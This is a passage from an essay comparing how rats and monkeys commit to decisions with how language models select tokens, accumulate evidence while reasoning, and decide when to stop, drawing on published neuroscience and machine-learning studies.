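Each rat put its nose into a central port and kept it there for 1.5 seconds. During the last 0.2 to 1 second, loudspeakers on its left and right played clicks at random times. The rat then turned to one side, and it received water if more clicks had come from that side. The two speakers together averaged 40 clicks a second, split 39 to 1 in the easiest trials and 26 to 14 in the hardest. Because the clicks were random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected the neurons and the rat's choice. They recorded from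 12 rats, typically from a few hundred neurons at a time, across six regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure that works closely with the cortex.

They first analyzed the recordings without assuming that there was a bound. A neural network learned to summarize the activity as a state $z$ that changes over time according to

$$\dot{z} = F(z,u) + \eta$$

where $\dot z$ is the rate of change, $u$ stands for the clicks and $\eta$ for noise. The function $F$ splits into two parts. $F(z,0)$ is how the state would change if there were no click, and $F(z,u)-F(z,0)$ is what a click adds. The split shows how far the state is moving under the influence of the sound and how far it is moving by itself.

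Two dimensions were enough to describe the state, which went through two phases. At first the clicks moved it, and it changed little between them. Later the clicks had hardly any effect, and the state moved by itself in a direction roughly at right angles to the earlier one. Earlier theories, in which self-generated change is important throughout, fitted the recordings less well. The researchers proposed that the rat decides at the transition between the phases.

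To find when the transition happened in each trial, they built a simpler model. Like the drift-diffusion model, it adds up the clicks until the total reaches a bound. The total then stops changing, and at the same moment the activity of every neuron starts to depend on it in a different way. They fitted this model to the neural activity, the clicks and the choices, and estimated a commitment time for each trial in which the total had probably reached a bound. These times varied widely and were not tied to the beginning or end of the sound. Some came a second or more before the rat moved.

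If these times mark real commitments, clicks that come afterwards shouldn't affect which way the rat goes. The researchers tested this on 9,397 trials in which the commitment came at least 0.2 seconds after the sound began and 0.2 seconds before it ended. They lined the trials up by commitment time and calculated how much the clicks at each moment had swayed the choice. Clicks influenced the choice until the commitment time, when their influence fell abruptly to zero. When the researchers lined up the same kind of data by the start of the sound, they saw a smooth curve instead of an abrupt drop, because the rats had committed at different times.

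This test is somewhat circular. The model used to date the commitment assumes that clicks stop counting at the bound, and it estimates the commitment time from the clicks and the choice as well as the neurons. But the test relates real clicks to real choices. If the rats had kept counting until the end, late clicks should still have affected their choices, whatever commitment time the model assigned. Consistent with the interpretation, the method also detected commitments more often when the evidence was strong, and the rats were less accurate on trials where it detected none.

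Luo and colleagues could tell when the rat committed in only about 35% of trials. In the others, the method may have missed the commitment, or the sound may have ended before the total reached a bound. In the second case, the rat still has to pick a side, and under the model's assumptions it picks whichever is ahead. An animal can therefore make a choice without having committed to it beforehand.

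An animal can prepare to move before it has committed to a choice. Neural activity favoring one side often began before the first click, because the outcome of earlier trials had biased the rat. An observer could often predict the rat's turn correctly from this activity, but the rat hadn't heard any of the evidence yet and could still be swayed by it.

### Competition without a moment of decision

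Some neuroscientists doubt that there is a moment of decision. Paul Cisek argues that the brain prepares several available actions at once, rather than deciding on one and then preparing it. These actions compete continuously while evidence, expected rewards and rules favor one or another. He calls this the affordance competition hypothesis, an affordance being an opportunity for action that the surroundings offer. As *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game* summarizes the hypothesis, no particular process makes decisions. Whichever brain area first commits to an action influences the others, and the result is a "distributed consensus".

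This picture is attractive for decisions outside the laboratory. *Embodied decisions as active inference* gives the example of a lion choosing which gazelle to chase. The lion can't stand still while it gathers evidence, and its options change as it runs. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes a cyclist on a country lane who makes a clear choice at a fork but otherwise adjusts the handlebars and brakes continuously. It calls dividing such behavior into separate decisions "a useful convenience" for experiments and models.

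Commitment can then become a matter of degree. In one of the simulations in *Embodied Choice*, moving towards a target makes it harder to change course. The simulation replaces the accumulated evidence $z$ with

$$z_{com} = z + g\,\frac{d_1-d_2}{d_1+d_2}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances to the two targets and $g$ sets the strength of the effect. Halfway between the targets the added term is zero. At a distance of 1 from one target and 3 from the other, it has half its maximum size and favors the nearer target. New evidence can still reverse the choice, but it has to outweigh a term that grows as the animal gets closer. Nothing in this equation marks an instant at which the animal has decided.

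In *We do not have a decider in our brain*, Rosdeitcher interviews a cognitive neuroscientist at Indiana University who raises a more sweeping objection. If something inside the brain made a person's decisions, it would need a decider of its own, and so on without end. This is a good argument against an inner person who reads the evidence and gives a verdict, but a much weaker one against a bound. Neurons that burst when their input is strong enough don't have to understand the evidence or weigh it again, so they don't need another decider inside them.

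Cisek's hypothesis is also closer to bounded accumulation than the contrast suggests. *Repetition effects in action planning reflect effector- but not hemisphere-specific coding* describes the competition as continuing until activity for one action reaches a threshold, after which that activity grows further and the rival actions are suppressed. The most relevant evidence comes from Cisek's group. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* reports recordings from regions of the cortex that plan and control movement. During deliberation, the evidence and a rising urgency signal moved the activity within a narrow range of patterns. When the animal committed, activity in the same cells shifted into a roughly orthogonal set of patterns.

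This is very similar to what Luo and colleagues found in rats, although the two groups started from different theories. A continuous competition can evidently end in an abrupt transition. Cisek therefore seems to have a stronger case for denying that the brain has a separate system for decisions than for denying that anything distinctive happens when an animal commits.

Decisions may not all be competitions between actions. Shadlen and Kiani suggest that a monkey that reports motion with its eyes may be deciding where to look. But *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex* found that activity in a monkey's prefrontal cortex first reflected what the monkey judged the stimulus to be, and only later, along a separate dimension, the movement it would make. At least in that task, the monkey seems to have judged the stimulus before it planned its movement.

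It is also uncertain whether the whole brain commits at one time. DePasquale, Brody and Pillow (2024), in *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, studied rats performing a similar click task and fitted a separate accumulator to each of three regions. One region gave more weight to early clicks, while another added up the clicks almost perfectly and wavered more between the two sides. None of the three matched the accumulator that best described the rats' choices. They had only 141 neurons, with at most five recorded together, so they could see much less detail in any single trial than Luo and colleagues could. Even so, the result suggests that a commitment may be a property of the whole animal rather than of any one part of its brain.

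A method can also make a decision seem to happen at a single moment. In some studies of intention, people watch a pointer go round a clock face and report where it was when they first felt the intention to move. *Decoding time from space* warns that such a clock makes it easy to treat a gradual process as an event with a time. A similar worry applies to the second model that Luo and colleagues used, which builds in an instantaneous switch. It applies less to their first analysis, which assumed no bound and still found two phases. The transition is therefore better supported than its exact timing, and the evidence for it comes from animals that had to keep still and choose between two fixed options. We don't yet know whether a lion in mid-chase goes through anything similar.

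### Signs of commitment

Neuroscientists require more of neural activity than that it predicts the animal's choice before they count it as part of a decision. Shadlen and Gold (2004), in *The Neurophysiology of Decision Making as a Window on Cognition*, look for activity that outlasts the sights and movements around it, accumulates the weight of evidence for and against the options, and is somehow connected to what the animal intends to do. Shadlen and Kiani also want to be able to distinguish the activity from a response to the stimulus and from a movement plan that reflects only the outcome, and they want it to match the animal's error rates, reaction times and confidence quantitatively.

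Those requirements identify the running total. Commitment also requires a stopping rule, and researchers should have some way to interfere with it. Stine and colleagues met this standard when they changed speed, bias and sensitivity together, in the combination that a higher bound would produce. If the animal has to wait before responding, the commitment should also be separable in time from the movement.

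The most direct sign that an animal has decided is that later evidence no longer influences its choice. This distinguishes commitment from settling, but only if the later evidence is strong enough, or the trials numerous enough, to reveal any remaining influence. When one option is far ahead, a little contrary evidence won't change the outcome even if the animal is still weighing evidence. A choice that later evidence no longer influences can still be reversed, since people and animals sometimes change their minds or cancel a movement after they have begun it.

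Later evidence can also lose its effect because the subject no longer notices it. Balsdon, Mamassian and Wyart (2021), in *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, ruled this out in people. Twenty participants watched a series of tilted patterns and judged which of two overlapping categories they came from. In one version, they answered whenever they felt ready. In another, the researchers replayed the same series and made them wait for a signal, sometimes showing at least four more patterns than they had ever needed before. The extra patterns hardly improved their accuracy, and a model in which they silently committed before the end explained their choices better than one in which they did not. Yet their confidence ratings reflected all the patterns, including those that came too late to affect the choice.

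## Is producing a single token a decision?

The smallest candidate for a decision is a single token, such as the "yes" in the chatbot's answer about the refund. It is easy to argue that producing this token is a decision. The network has scored every token in its vocabulary, so the alternatives are explicit, whereas neuroscientists have to infer what options a monkey is weighing. The scores depend on the context, and "no" would probably have scored higher than "yes" if the reasoning had contained "36 days" instead of "26 days". The software then selects one token, and every later forward pass takes it as input.

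The scoring can also involve a lot of computation. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes how Anthropic's Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network tracks how many characters the line already has and compares this with the expected length, by rotating curves in a six-dimensional space.

One argument against calling a single token a decision is that the sampler's random number selects it, not the network. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that randomness "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship", and that a model neither endorses its output nor evaluates the alternatives. Most tokens also seem too trivial to count. If each one were a decision, a 300-token reply would contain 300 decisions, many of them about how to complete a word.

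### Does it matter where the randomness comes from?

Chance can settle close choices in animals too. Neuroscientists still say that a monkey decided when noise alone pushes its running total of evidence to the threshold for a choice. The objection must therefore be that a language model's noise comes from the wrong source.

But the noise can be moved without changing the model's behavior. Instead of drawing one random number after the softmax, the software can draw a separate number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each token and select the token with the highest value of

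$$\frac{s_i}{T} + g_i, \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

This procedure selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. At temperature 1, the chatbot's scores are 2 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0 for "perhaps". If the noise terms $g_i$ happen to be −0.2, 1.5 and 0.3, the totals are 1.8, 2.5 and 0.3, and the answer is "no". The noise now acts on the options while they compete, rather as it does in a brain, and an engineer could build it into the network's last layer. Nobody could tell from the outputs which version was running. It would be odd if this change made selecting a token a decision when it wasn't one before.

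The timing of the noise is a bigger difference. In the monkey, noise enters while evidence is still arriving, so later evidence can outweigh it, and a higher bound makes this more likely. The sampler draws its random number after the network has finished scoring that token. Still, the network's scores largely determine how much the draw can affect the result. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 99.9%, the sampler will almost always pick "yes".

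Greedy decoding uses no random number, so outside chance doesn't select the token. But if that were enough to make the token a decision, an operator could turn a model's decisions on and off by changing the temperature, even though the network does the same computation on the same text at any temperature.

Randomness therefore can't be the reason a token fails to count as a decision, and Keshet's argument doesn't depend on it. Keshet lists greedy decoding as another sampling strategy and ties free action not to unpredictability but to ownership and responsiveness to reasons, which are no easier to achieve at temperature 0 than at temperature 1.

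### Picking a word and choosing one

Selecting between synonyms looks like picking. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where "company" and "company's" are both likely and mean nearly the same thing. As with the shopper's cans of soup, nothing in the context explains why the model writes one rather than the other, and the selection has no important consequences.

Filler words are harder to classify. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that whether a model writes "a" or "an" can depend on a word it hasn't written yet. In all 23 models, steering towards an answer that begins with a consonant made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often before the answer. In such cases, the article follows from a selection that the network seems to have made already, so if there was a decision, it came before the article.

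A near-tie between "yes" and "no" isn't a case of indifference either, because only one of them is correct. *Uncertainty without Qualification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that next-token probabilities don't show whether a question is underdetermined or the model lacks information. Sampling a token resembles picking if the question is underdetermined, but is closer to guessing if the model lacks information.

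Sometimes the text even contains a decisive reason to select a different token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes a physics question that GPT-3.5 answered with an acceleration of 9.8 m/s², although the equation it had just written works out to 8.9, the correct answer. For the first digit, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. The model may have favored 9.8 because it is the familiar figure for gravity on Earth.

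### How much can one token change?

To find out which tokens matter to the final answer, Bigelow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer questions and then went back to every position in each answer. For each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, they had the model write 30 new continuations and recorded the final answers. Weighting these by the tokens' probabilities gives a distribution of final answers at each position. They call a token a forking token if this distribution changes abruptly there. One analysis took about a million tokens, so they studied only about 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

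They found an abrupt change in 63% of puzzles about joining the last letters of names and 43% of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 7% of short stories and in no questions about coin flips. Some of these changes occurred at unlikely places, such as an opening parenthesis.

For one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia", and almost all continuations from there ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. The text was decoded greedily, so "Mia" was the most probable next token rather than a random draw, which shows that the most probable next token doesn't always lead to the most probable answer.

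These results probably overstate how sensitive answers are to single tokens. With 30 continuations, an estimate of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so estimates vary even when the true probability hasn't changed. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 200 continuations for each alternative on 100 exam questions, and 1,000 for a closer look at two. In Llama-3-8B, the token-by-token curves became smooth except at a few forking points, so most of the smaller fluctuations had been sampling error.

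There is also a mathematical limit to what one token can do. Suppose a token has probability $p$. Let $q$ be the chance of a correct final answer just before it, $q_1$ the chance just after it, and $q_2$ the average chance if the model writes something else instead. Then $q = p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_2$, and so

$$q - q_1 = (1-p)(q_2 - q_1) \le 1-p$$

A token that was 99% probable can't lower the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. A token can have a large effect only if the model was reasonably likely to write something else.

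This limit casts doubt on part of a larger study. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,610 solutions to math problems by seven models, with 64 continuations sampled from each position. It flagged 709 tokens at which the measured chance of a correct answer fell by at least 18 percentage points. Depending on the model, 38% to 82% of these were the most probable token, which suggests that models often go wrong without an unlucky draw. But between 9% and 48% of the flagged tokens had a probability above 99%, and such tokens can't have caused drops of that size. The most likely explanation is sampling error, because testing every token in so many solutions will produce some large drops by chance.

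Many of the other flagged tokens do seem to affect whether a solution is correct. Ko and colleagues took solutions that had gone wrong and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first flagged token. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the continuations from before the token were correct, compared with 23% from after it. More than half of the tokens flagged for that model were not its most probable choice, so random sampling played a large part in its failures. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 38% and 36%, though from only four solutions.

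### Uncertain tokens

Because a token can matter only if it had serious competitors, researchers often look for consequential tokens where the model is uncertain. The usual measure is the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is 0 when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. For the chatbot's "yes", "no" and "perhaps" at temperature 1 it is 0.83.

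*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while reasoning about competition math. About half had an entropy below 0.01, so the top token had a probability of more than 99.8%. Only a fifth were above 0.672. The lowest-entropy tokens mostly completed words or expressions, while the highest-entropy tokens included "however", "suppose" and "wait", which can send the reasoning in a new direction.

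Wang and colleagues then restricted reinforcement learning to the most uncertain fifth of tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this worked about as well as training on all tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 11 points higher on a 2025 competition than one trained on all tokens. Training only on the other four fifths worked much less well. Models seem to learn reasoning mainly from a minority of tokens.

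High entropy is still an imperfect sign that a token matters, as "company" and "company's" show. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared three ways of choosing where to replace a base model's token with one from a version trained by reinforcement learning. Entropy did worst. It favored transition words such as "thus", while the other two measures favored tokens more specific to math. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) also found that forks in competition math were often symbols such as "=" or "2". On one set of problems, 83% of the forks came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one.

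If these tokens were choices about how to reach the right answer, we would expect the model to favor the tokens that help. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this at uncertain positions in 500 solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, running 128 continuations from every plausible token and comparing the success rates. The best and worst tokens at a position differed by 7.3 points on average, but that figure is hard to interpret because sampling error alone would put about 10 points between the best and worst of five equally good tokens with a success rate of 50%.

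Yang and colleagues also measured how well the better of two tokens can be identified. The model's own probabilities scored 50.9%, where 50% is chance, and a probe of its internal activity scored 58.7%. They then intervened at up to 64 uncertain positions in new solutions.

| How the token was selected | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.2% |
| Most probable token | 50.6% |
| Any plausible token, with equal chances | 51.8% |
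| Token favored by the probe | 54.5% |

The first three results are too close to tell apart, so at these positions it made no measurable difference whether the model wrote its most probable token or one picked at random from the plausible ones. The probe's advantage suggests that the network contained some information about which token was better that its probabilities didn't reflect. This is one small model, and larger ones may do better.

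### From a 3% profit to a 3% loss

*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one sampled word turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The task is to find a bookseller's profit or loss on a book priced at 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 makes a 10% profit.

The book cost 27.50/1.10 = 25.00, so a price of 25.75 gives a profit of 0.75, or 3%. Llama-3.2-3B worked out the cost correctly. It then wrote "Now, we can calculate the", and the next token was "loss". That token sharply shifted the likely outcome from a 3% profit to a 3% loss. The model went on to define the loss as the cost minus the selling price, which comes to −0.75. A negative loss is a profit, but the model's final answer was a 3% loss.

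Zur and colleagues also tried steering the model towards "3% profit" from different points in the text. This worked fairly well before "loss" and hardly at all from that word on. The result resembles the experiment in which clicks stopped influencing a rat's choice once it had committed. But every later pass would process the written word "loss", so the resistance to steering may have come from that word rather than from a lasting state inside the network. Zur and colleagues examined only four examples this way.

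### Does a consequential token meet the criteria?

Other words could plausibly have appeared in place of "loss", as must be true of any consequential token, and the word strongly influenced what the model wrote next. The answer also seems to have settled there. But the token appeared as soon as the software selected it, so there was no period during which it remained preferred.

Sensitivity to reasons is only partly present. The context made "loss" a sensible word to write in a problem about profit and loss, but the cost and the price were both in the text and pointed to "profit". The results from Qwen3-1.7B suggest that this insensitivity may be common at uncertain positions. Stability is doubtful too. A written token stays in the text whether or not anything in the network still supports it, whereas the stability Bratman describes belongs to a state of the agent. (A model can still write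 a correction later.)

Whether the selection belongs to the system depends on how demanding that criterion is. An interpretationist can credit the word to the network and sampler together, even though a random number helped select it. Mele, however, requires an act of forming an intention. Writing "loss" determined whether the answer would be a profit or a loss, but there is no evidence that the model wrote it to settle this.

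Bigelow and colleagues compare a forking token to a slip of the tongue. A storyteller who says that Billy woke up in a "hole", meaning a "hotel", is unlikely to change the story to fit. A language model might, and they suggest that models "truly decide what to say next on the fly". But the comparison seems to suggest that producing the token is not itself a decision. The word "hole" is a slip because the speaker had already decided on a hotel. If the model had made no comparable decision before the word appeared, the word set the course of the story without any decision having been made.

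## Does a model accumulate evidence before it answers?

A monkey watching moving dots adds up evidence until it has enough, and then commits. A language model produces each token in a single forward pass, which leaves little room to accumulate evidence this way, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Two research groups have tested models on text versions of the laboratory tasks.

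### Which letter came up more often?

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, replaced the dots with letters. A model received one capital letter per turn of a conversation and then had to identify which of two target letters had appeared more often. In the basic version, a sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. The researchers filled in "WAIT" as the model's reply to every letter but the last, so it always received the whole sequence before answering. They ran each trial in two ways from the same history, either requiring an immediate answer or letting the model reason first for up to 4,096 tokens.

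A running total would solve the task. It starts at zero, goes up by one for one target and down by one for the other, and its sign after the last letter gives the answer. A model could carry such a total from turn to turn in its internal activity. To find out whether the answers depended on the letters in the way a total would require, Xue and colleagues used a tool from research on animals called the integration kernel. They took the model's final preference $y$, the score of one target minus the score of the other just before the answer, and fitted the regression

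$$y = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + \varepsilon$$

where $n$ is the number of letters, $x_i$ is 1 if letter $i$ is the first target, −1 if it is the second and 0 if it is neither, $b$ is a constant preference and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the letters don't explain. The weight $w_i$ measures how far a letter at position $i$ moves the final preference. The kernel is the whole series of weights, and for a perfect counter they are all equal.

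Suppose a sequence is E, E, H. With weights of 1, 1 and 1, the preference for E is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the model correctly answers E. With weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 1, the preference is 0.2 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.7, and the model answers H because H came last.

Direct answers were closer to the second case. Averaged over seven models, the first letter had a little weight, most of the sequence had hardly any, and the last few letters had far more. Judged by the average log probability of the correct letter, the models did worse than an even guess in all but the two conditions with the most lopsided counts. This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the models weren't necessarily wrong more than half the time. They also did worse on longer sequences, even though the winning letter led by six in a sequence of 60 and only by two in a sequence of 20. All seven models use at most 12 billion parameters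 per token, so larger ones might do better. Xue and colleagues didn't test people for comparison.

The kernel doesn't show why early letters have so little influence. If an accumulator gives evidence at time $t$ the weight $w(t)$, and that evidence then decays with time constant $\tau$, the kernel at the final time $T$ shows only the product $w(t)\,e^{-(T-t)/\tau}$. A model that gave the early letters little weight from the start would produce the same curve as one that gave them more weight but lost the evidence over time.

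When the models reasoned first, the weights became almost equal, even though the model's attention when it answered was still concentrated on the first and last letters. The chains of thought suggest that the model relied on counts it had written down. In the examples that Xue and colleagues examined, it went back through the letters in order, wrote down counts and sometimes checked them, and part of its attention at the final answer went to those counts. The evidence that the counts produced the answer is indirect, because Xue and colleagues chose these examples for illustration and didn't alter the counts to see whether the answer changed.

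Another experiment tested whether practice helps. Models played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, without reasoning, and with feedback after each game on whether they were right. They could answer early, and did so in about 12% of games. Over the ten games, the models became more confident in their choices but gave less probability to the correct letter and even more weight to the last letter. The feedback may not have caused this, because the conversation also grew longer and filled up with letters from earlier games. But confidence in an accumulator should reflect the evidence, and here the models became more confident while using the evidence less well.

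### Does closer evidence mean longer reasoning?

In the drift-diffusion model, weaker evidence makes decisions slower. For example, a person might read letters from an endless random stream and stop as soon as one target letter has appeared ten more times than the other. When they stop depends only on the letters they have already read. Reaching that lead takes 92 letters on average if the targets appear in a ratio of 52.5 to 47.5, but 48 if the ratio is 60 to 40.

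The models' reasoning, by contrast, got much longer as the number of letters increased and only somewhat shorter as the counts moved apart, over the same range of ratios as in this example. They seem to have recounted all the letters, even as the result became clear.

That is a poor match for a bounded accumulator, but it may be a sensible way to do this task. With 22 letters against 18, the winner is certain only when one letter has appeared 21 times, which in a shuffled sequence happens on average at about the 37th letter. Even with 24 against 16, it happens at about the 34th. A model that stopped as soon as the winner was certain would therefore skip only a few letters. These models didn't use a bound here, but they might in a task that rewarded stopping early.

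Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, propose that the length of a model's reasoning is analogous to human response time. They gave models a list of trials and asked which two of up to 16 variables determined the outcome. Reasoning grew longer with more variables and with more trials. It was also longer when the rule was "one or the other but not both", under which a single trial usually rules out fewer candidates. An accumulator would similarly take longer when each piece of evidence is weaker, but extra trials shouldn't delay it, because it stops once it has enough evidence. Reasoning length seems to depend mostly on how much material the model has to work through, and only partly on how informative that material is.

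### Choosing what to look at

The letter task is unlike most decisions under uncertainty because the letters determine the answer exactly and the model cannot choose which ones it sees. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that differs from the letter task in both respects. Pressing any of four buttons shows red or green. One button is biased and shows red 90% of the time, while the other three show red 50% of the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and then says which one is biased. Of the 50 people who took part, 46 completed 100 games each.

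A red result is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if the pressed button is the biased one, and a green result is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. Multiplying the ratios for all of a button's results gives the weight of evidence for that button. By the end of one game, button C had shown five reds and two greens, A had shown three reds and one green, and B and D had each shown one red and one green.

| Button | Weight of evidence | Probability of being biased |
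|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17 | 44% |
| C | 1.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.76 | 29% |
| B | 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 14% |
| D | 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 14% |

Guiomar and colleagues gave this history to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. At its low reasoning setting, the model wrote that C had been red twice, which was true of the first two rounds, and answered C. At the high setting, it listed and counted all fifteen results and correctly answered A. But although it included all the evidence, it weighed it wrongly, comparing the proportions of red (75% for A and 71% for C) instead of multiplying likelihoods. Under that rule, a button with one red in one press would rank above a button with nine reds in ten, although the evidence for the second is 22 times as strong.

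To describe such differences, the researchers fitted a model of behavior with a memory parameter, $\beta$. When $\beta$ is zero, evidence from every round counts equally. When it is positive, evidence from round $u$ has the weight $e^{-\beta(t-u)}$ by round $t$, so with $\beta = 0.2$ a result from ten rounds ago counts for only 14% of its original value. When it is negative, the weight is $e^{\beta(u-1)}$ and the earliest results dominate. The low setting of gpt-oss-20b had a negative value, the opposite of the bias towards recent letters in Xue and colleagues' direct answers. Extended reasoning usually moved $\beta$ closer to zero. (The parameter is hard to estimate for models that choose almost at random.)

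The game also separates two ways of falling short of the best possible player, who would win 67.8% of games. Sampling loss is the shortfall due to which buttons a player pressed, even if they then made the best possible guess from what those buttons showed. Inference loss is the further shortfall from making a worse guess. People won about 61% of games, losing 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference.

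For the eight models tested at both settings, extended reasoning cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 points, from about 14 to 3, and sampling loss by 3.0, from about 8 to 5. Inference loss had more room to fall, but it also fell by a larger proportion, nearly four fifths compared with a little over a third. The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the gap, since gpt-oss-20b at its high setting wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each press and only 2,000 to 5,000 before the final answer.

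Better accumulation is only part of the improvement in inference. Across the models, a parameter for how sharply the final choice follows the accumulated evidence accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss. A model can accumulate evidence well and still make little use of it when choosing. That may also be why sampling lagged behind inference. The best strategy in this game is to press whichever available button currently looks most likely to be biased, and models that picked the most likely button at the end did so less consistently while sampling.

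### Does anything act as a bound?

Neither experiment tests well for a bound, because the game fixes the number of rounds and the researchers made the models wait for the last letter. The chain of thought offers a better test, because a reasoning model ends it by writing a marker, which is a token with a probability like any other. If something like a bound were at work, the model should write the marker once it is confident enough.

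Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, forced Nemotron-Nano-8B to answer at points throughout 480 chains of thought on competition math. They measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Answers with higher confidence were more often correct and more often matched the model's final answer. But after confidence first reached 0.95, the model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens, and in many cases more than 10,000.

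A bound might lie above 0.95, but other work makes it doubtful that any fixed level of confidence could serve as one. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tried thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 on a smaller DeepSeek model and found none that stopped reasoning both safely and early. *SanSi* (2026) studied a model that runs its input through the same layers repeatedly. The model's confidence kept rising after its answers had stopped changing, including on wrong answers. Wrong answers that never changed ended with an average confidence of 0.782, compared with 0.763 for right answers that the model had reached by changing its answer.

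A model should stop reasoning when the expected gain in accuracy no longer justifies the extra computation, rather than at a fixed level of confidence. It might continue at 90% confidence if a quick check could catch an error, and stop at 40% if it had no promising approaches left to try. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the chance that an answer forced now would be correct from the chance that the final answer will be correct. It defines "drift" as the expected change in the first from one more step of reasoning. Drift can be negative, which means another step is expected to make a correct answer less likely.

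In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that models can detect that point, but that ordinary sampling hides this ability. In one of their examples, a model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452 before stopping. More than half of the correct solutions they examined continued after reaching the answer. They then searched among possible continuations for chains of thought whose tokens had a high average probability. On 100 math problems, the search raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and shortened its reasoning from 3,126 tokens to 2,213. In the chains that the search kept, the end marker tended to be the top candidate as soon as it appeared among the candidates.

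This shows that the model could have written shorter and better solutions, but not that it knew when to stop in the ones it wrote. Unlike the researchers, the model didn't know which answer was correct, so when it continued after reaching that answer, it may have been checking its work rather than failing to notice that the problem was solved.

The end marker behaves more like a sign of commitment. *SyncThink* (2026) reports that the marker's rank among all possible next tokens stayed around the thousandth place even when cutting the reasoning off would have barely reduced accuracy, and then climbed steadily to first. That resembles the late change in an animal's brain activity when it commits. But a rising probability of stopping may only be preparation for stopping. Stine and colleagues had to interfere with the colliculus to show that it helps set a monkey's bound, and nobody seems to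 have done the equivalent for a model's end marker.

A training method tested by Hosseini and colleagues comes closest to such an intervention. They trained four models to state their confidence at intermediate points in their reasoning, without a reward for brevity or a rule for stopping. The models then wrote 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average, with almost the same accuracy. Training on randomly shuffled confidence values had a weaker effect or none. So the length of reasoning probably depends partly on something related to confidence, though training changes a network in many ways and can't isolate a threshold.

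Engineers can also add a bound. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) describes software with two thresholds, an upper one that stops the reasoning when the model is confident and a lower one that stops it when the problem looks hopeless. A model run with this software has a real bound, but the bound is a property of the network and the software combined.

### Keeping count in the text and in the network

If a model accumulates evidence by writing it down, one might object that the evidence accumulates in the text rather than in the model. This would matter for the criterion of ownership. Whether the objection holds depends partly on how much the network contributes.

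Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, had models count records about cities scattered through a long passage. When the models reasoned before answering, they listed the records one by one. The researchers then erased the network's internal activity at selected parts of the text just before the final answer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 97% when they erased the activity at the original records, but fell to 1% when they erased it at the list the model had written. Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy stayed at 70% in the first case and fell to 15% in the second. This shows that the answer came from the written list. The letter-counting study used a similar task but lacked this causal test.

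The network also kept track of its place in the list. Shan and colleagues used lists without numbers and copied the internal activity from one item onto the item before it. Qwen then skipped a record, as if it had already listed it, in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma did so in 21 of 30. Without the change, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma did so twice. The copied activity contained information about the record as well as the count, so this doesn't isolate a pure counter. But the text was the same with and without the change, so the text alone can't explain the skipping.

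Some models can keep a running total without writing anything. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count strings of identical items. Each measured model was reliable up to a certain length and then failed abruptly, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. The researchers replaced gpt-oss-20b's internal activity at the last few items with activity from a string of a different length. When more items followed, the model continued exactly from the other string's total in 10 of 13 cases. Two other models did so in fewer than half of cases. The letter-counting study didn't look for such a hidden total. These results suggest one might exist even where direct answers are poor.

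Reasoning didn't raise the median limit on counting identical items. Dai and Fan attribute this to the fact that a written note has to refer to something the model can find again, and the model can't tell identical items apart. Reasoning did make a difference in a task about tracking objects as they swapped places. Changing one model's internal activity altered its immediate answers, but when the model reasoned first, it reread the history and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.

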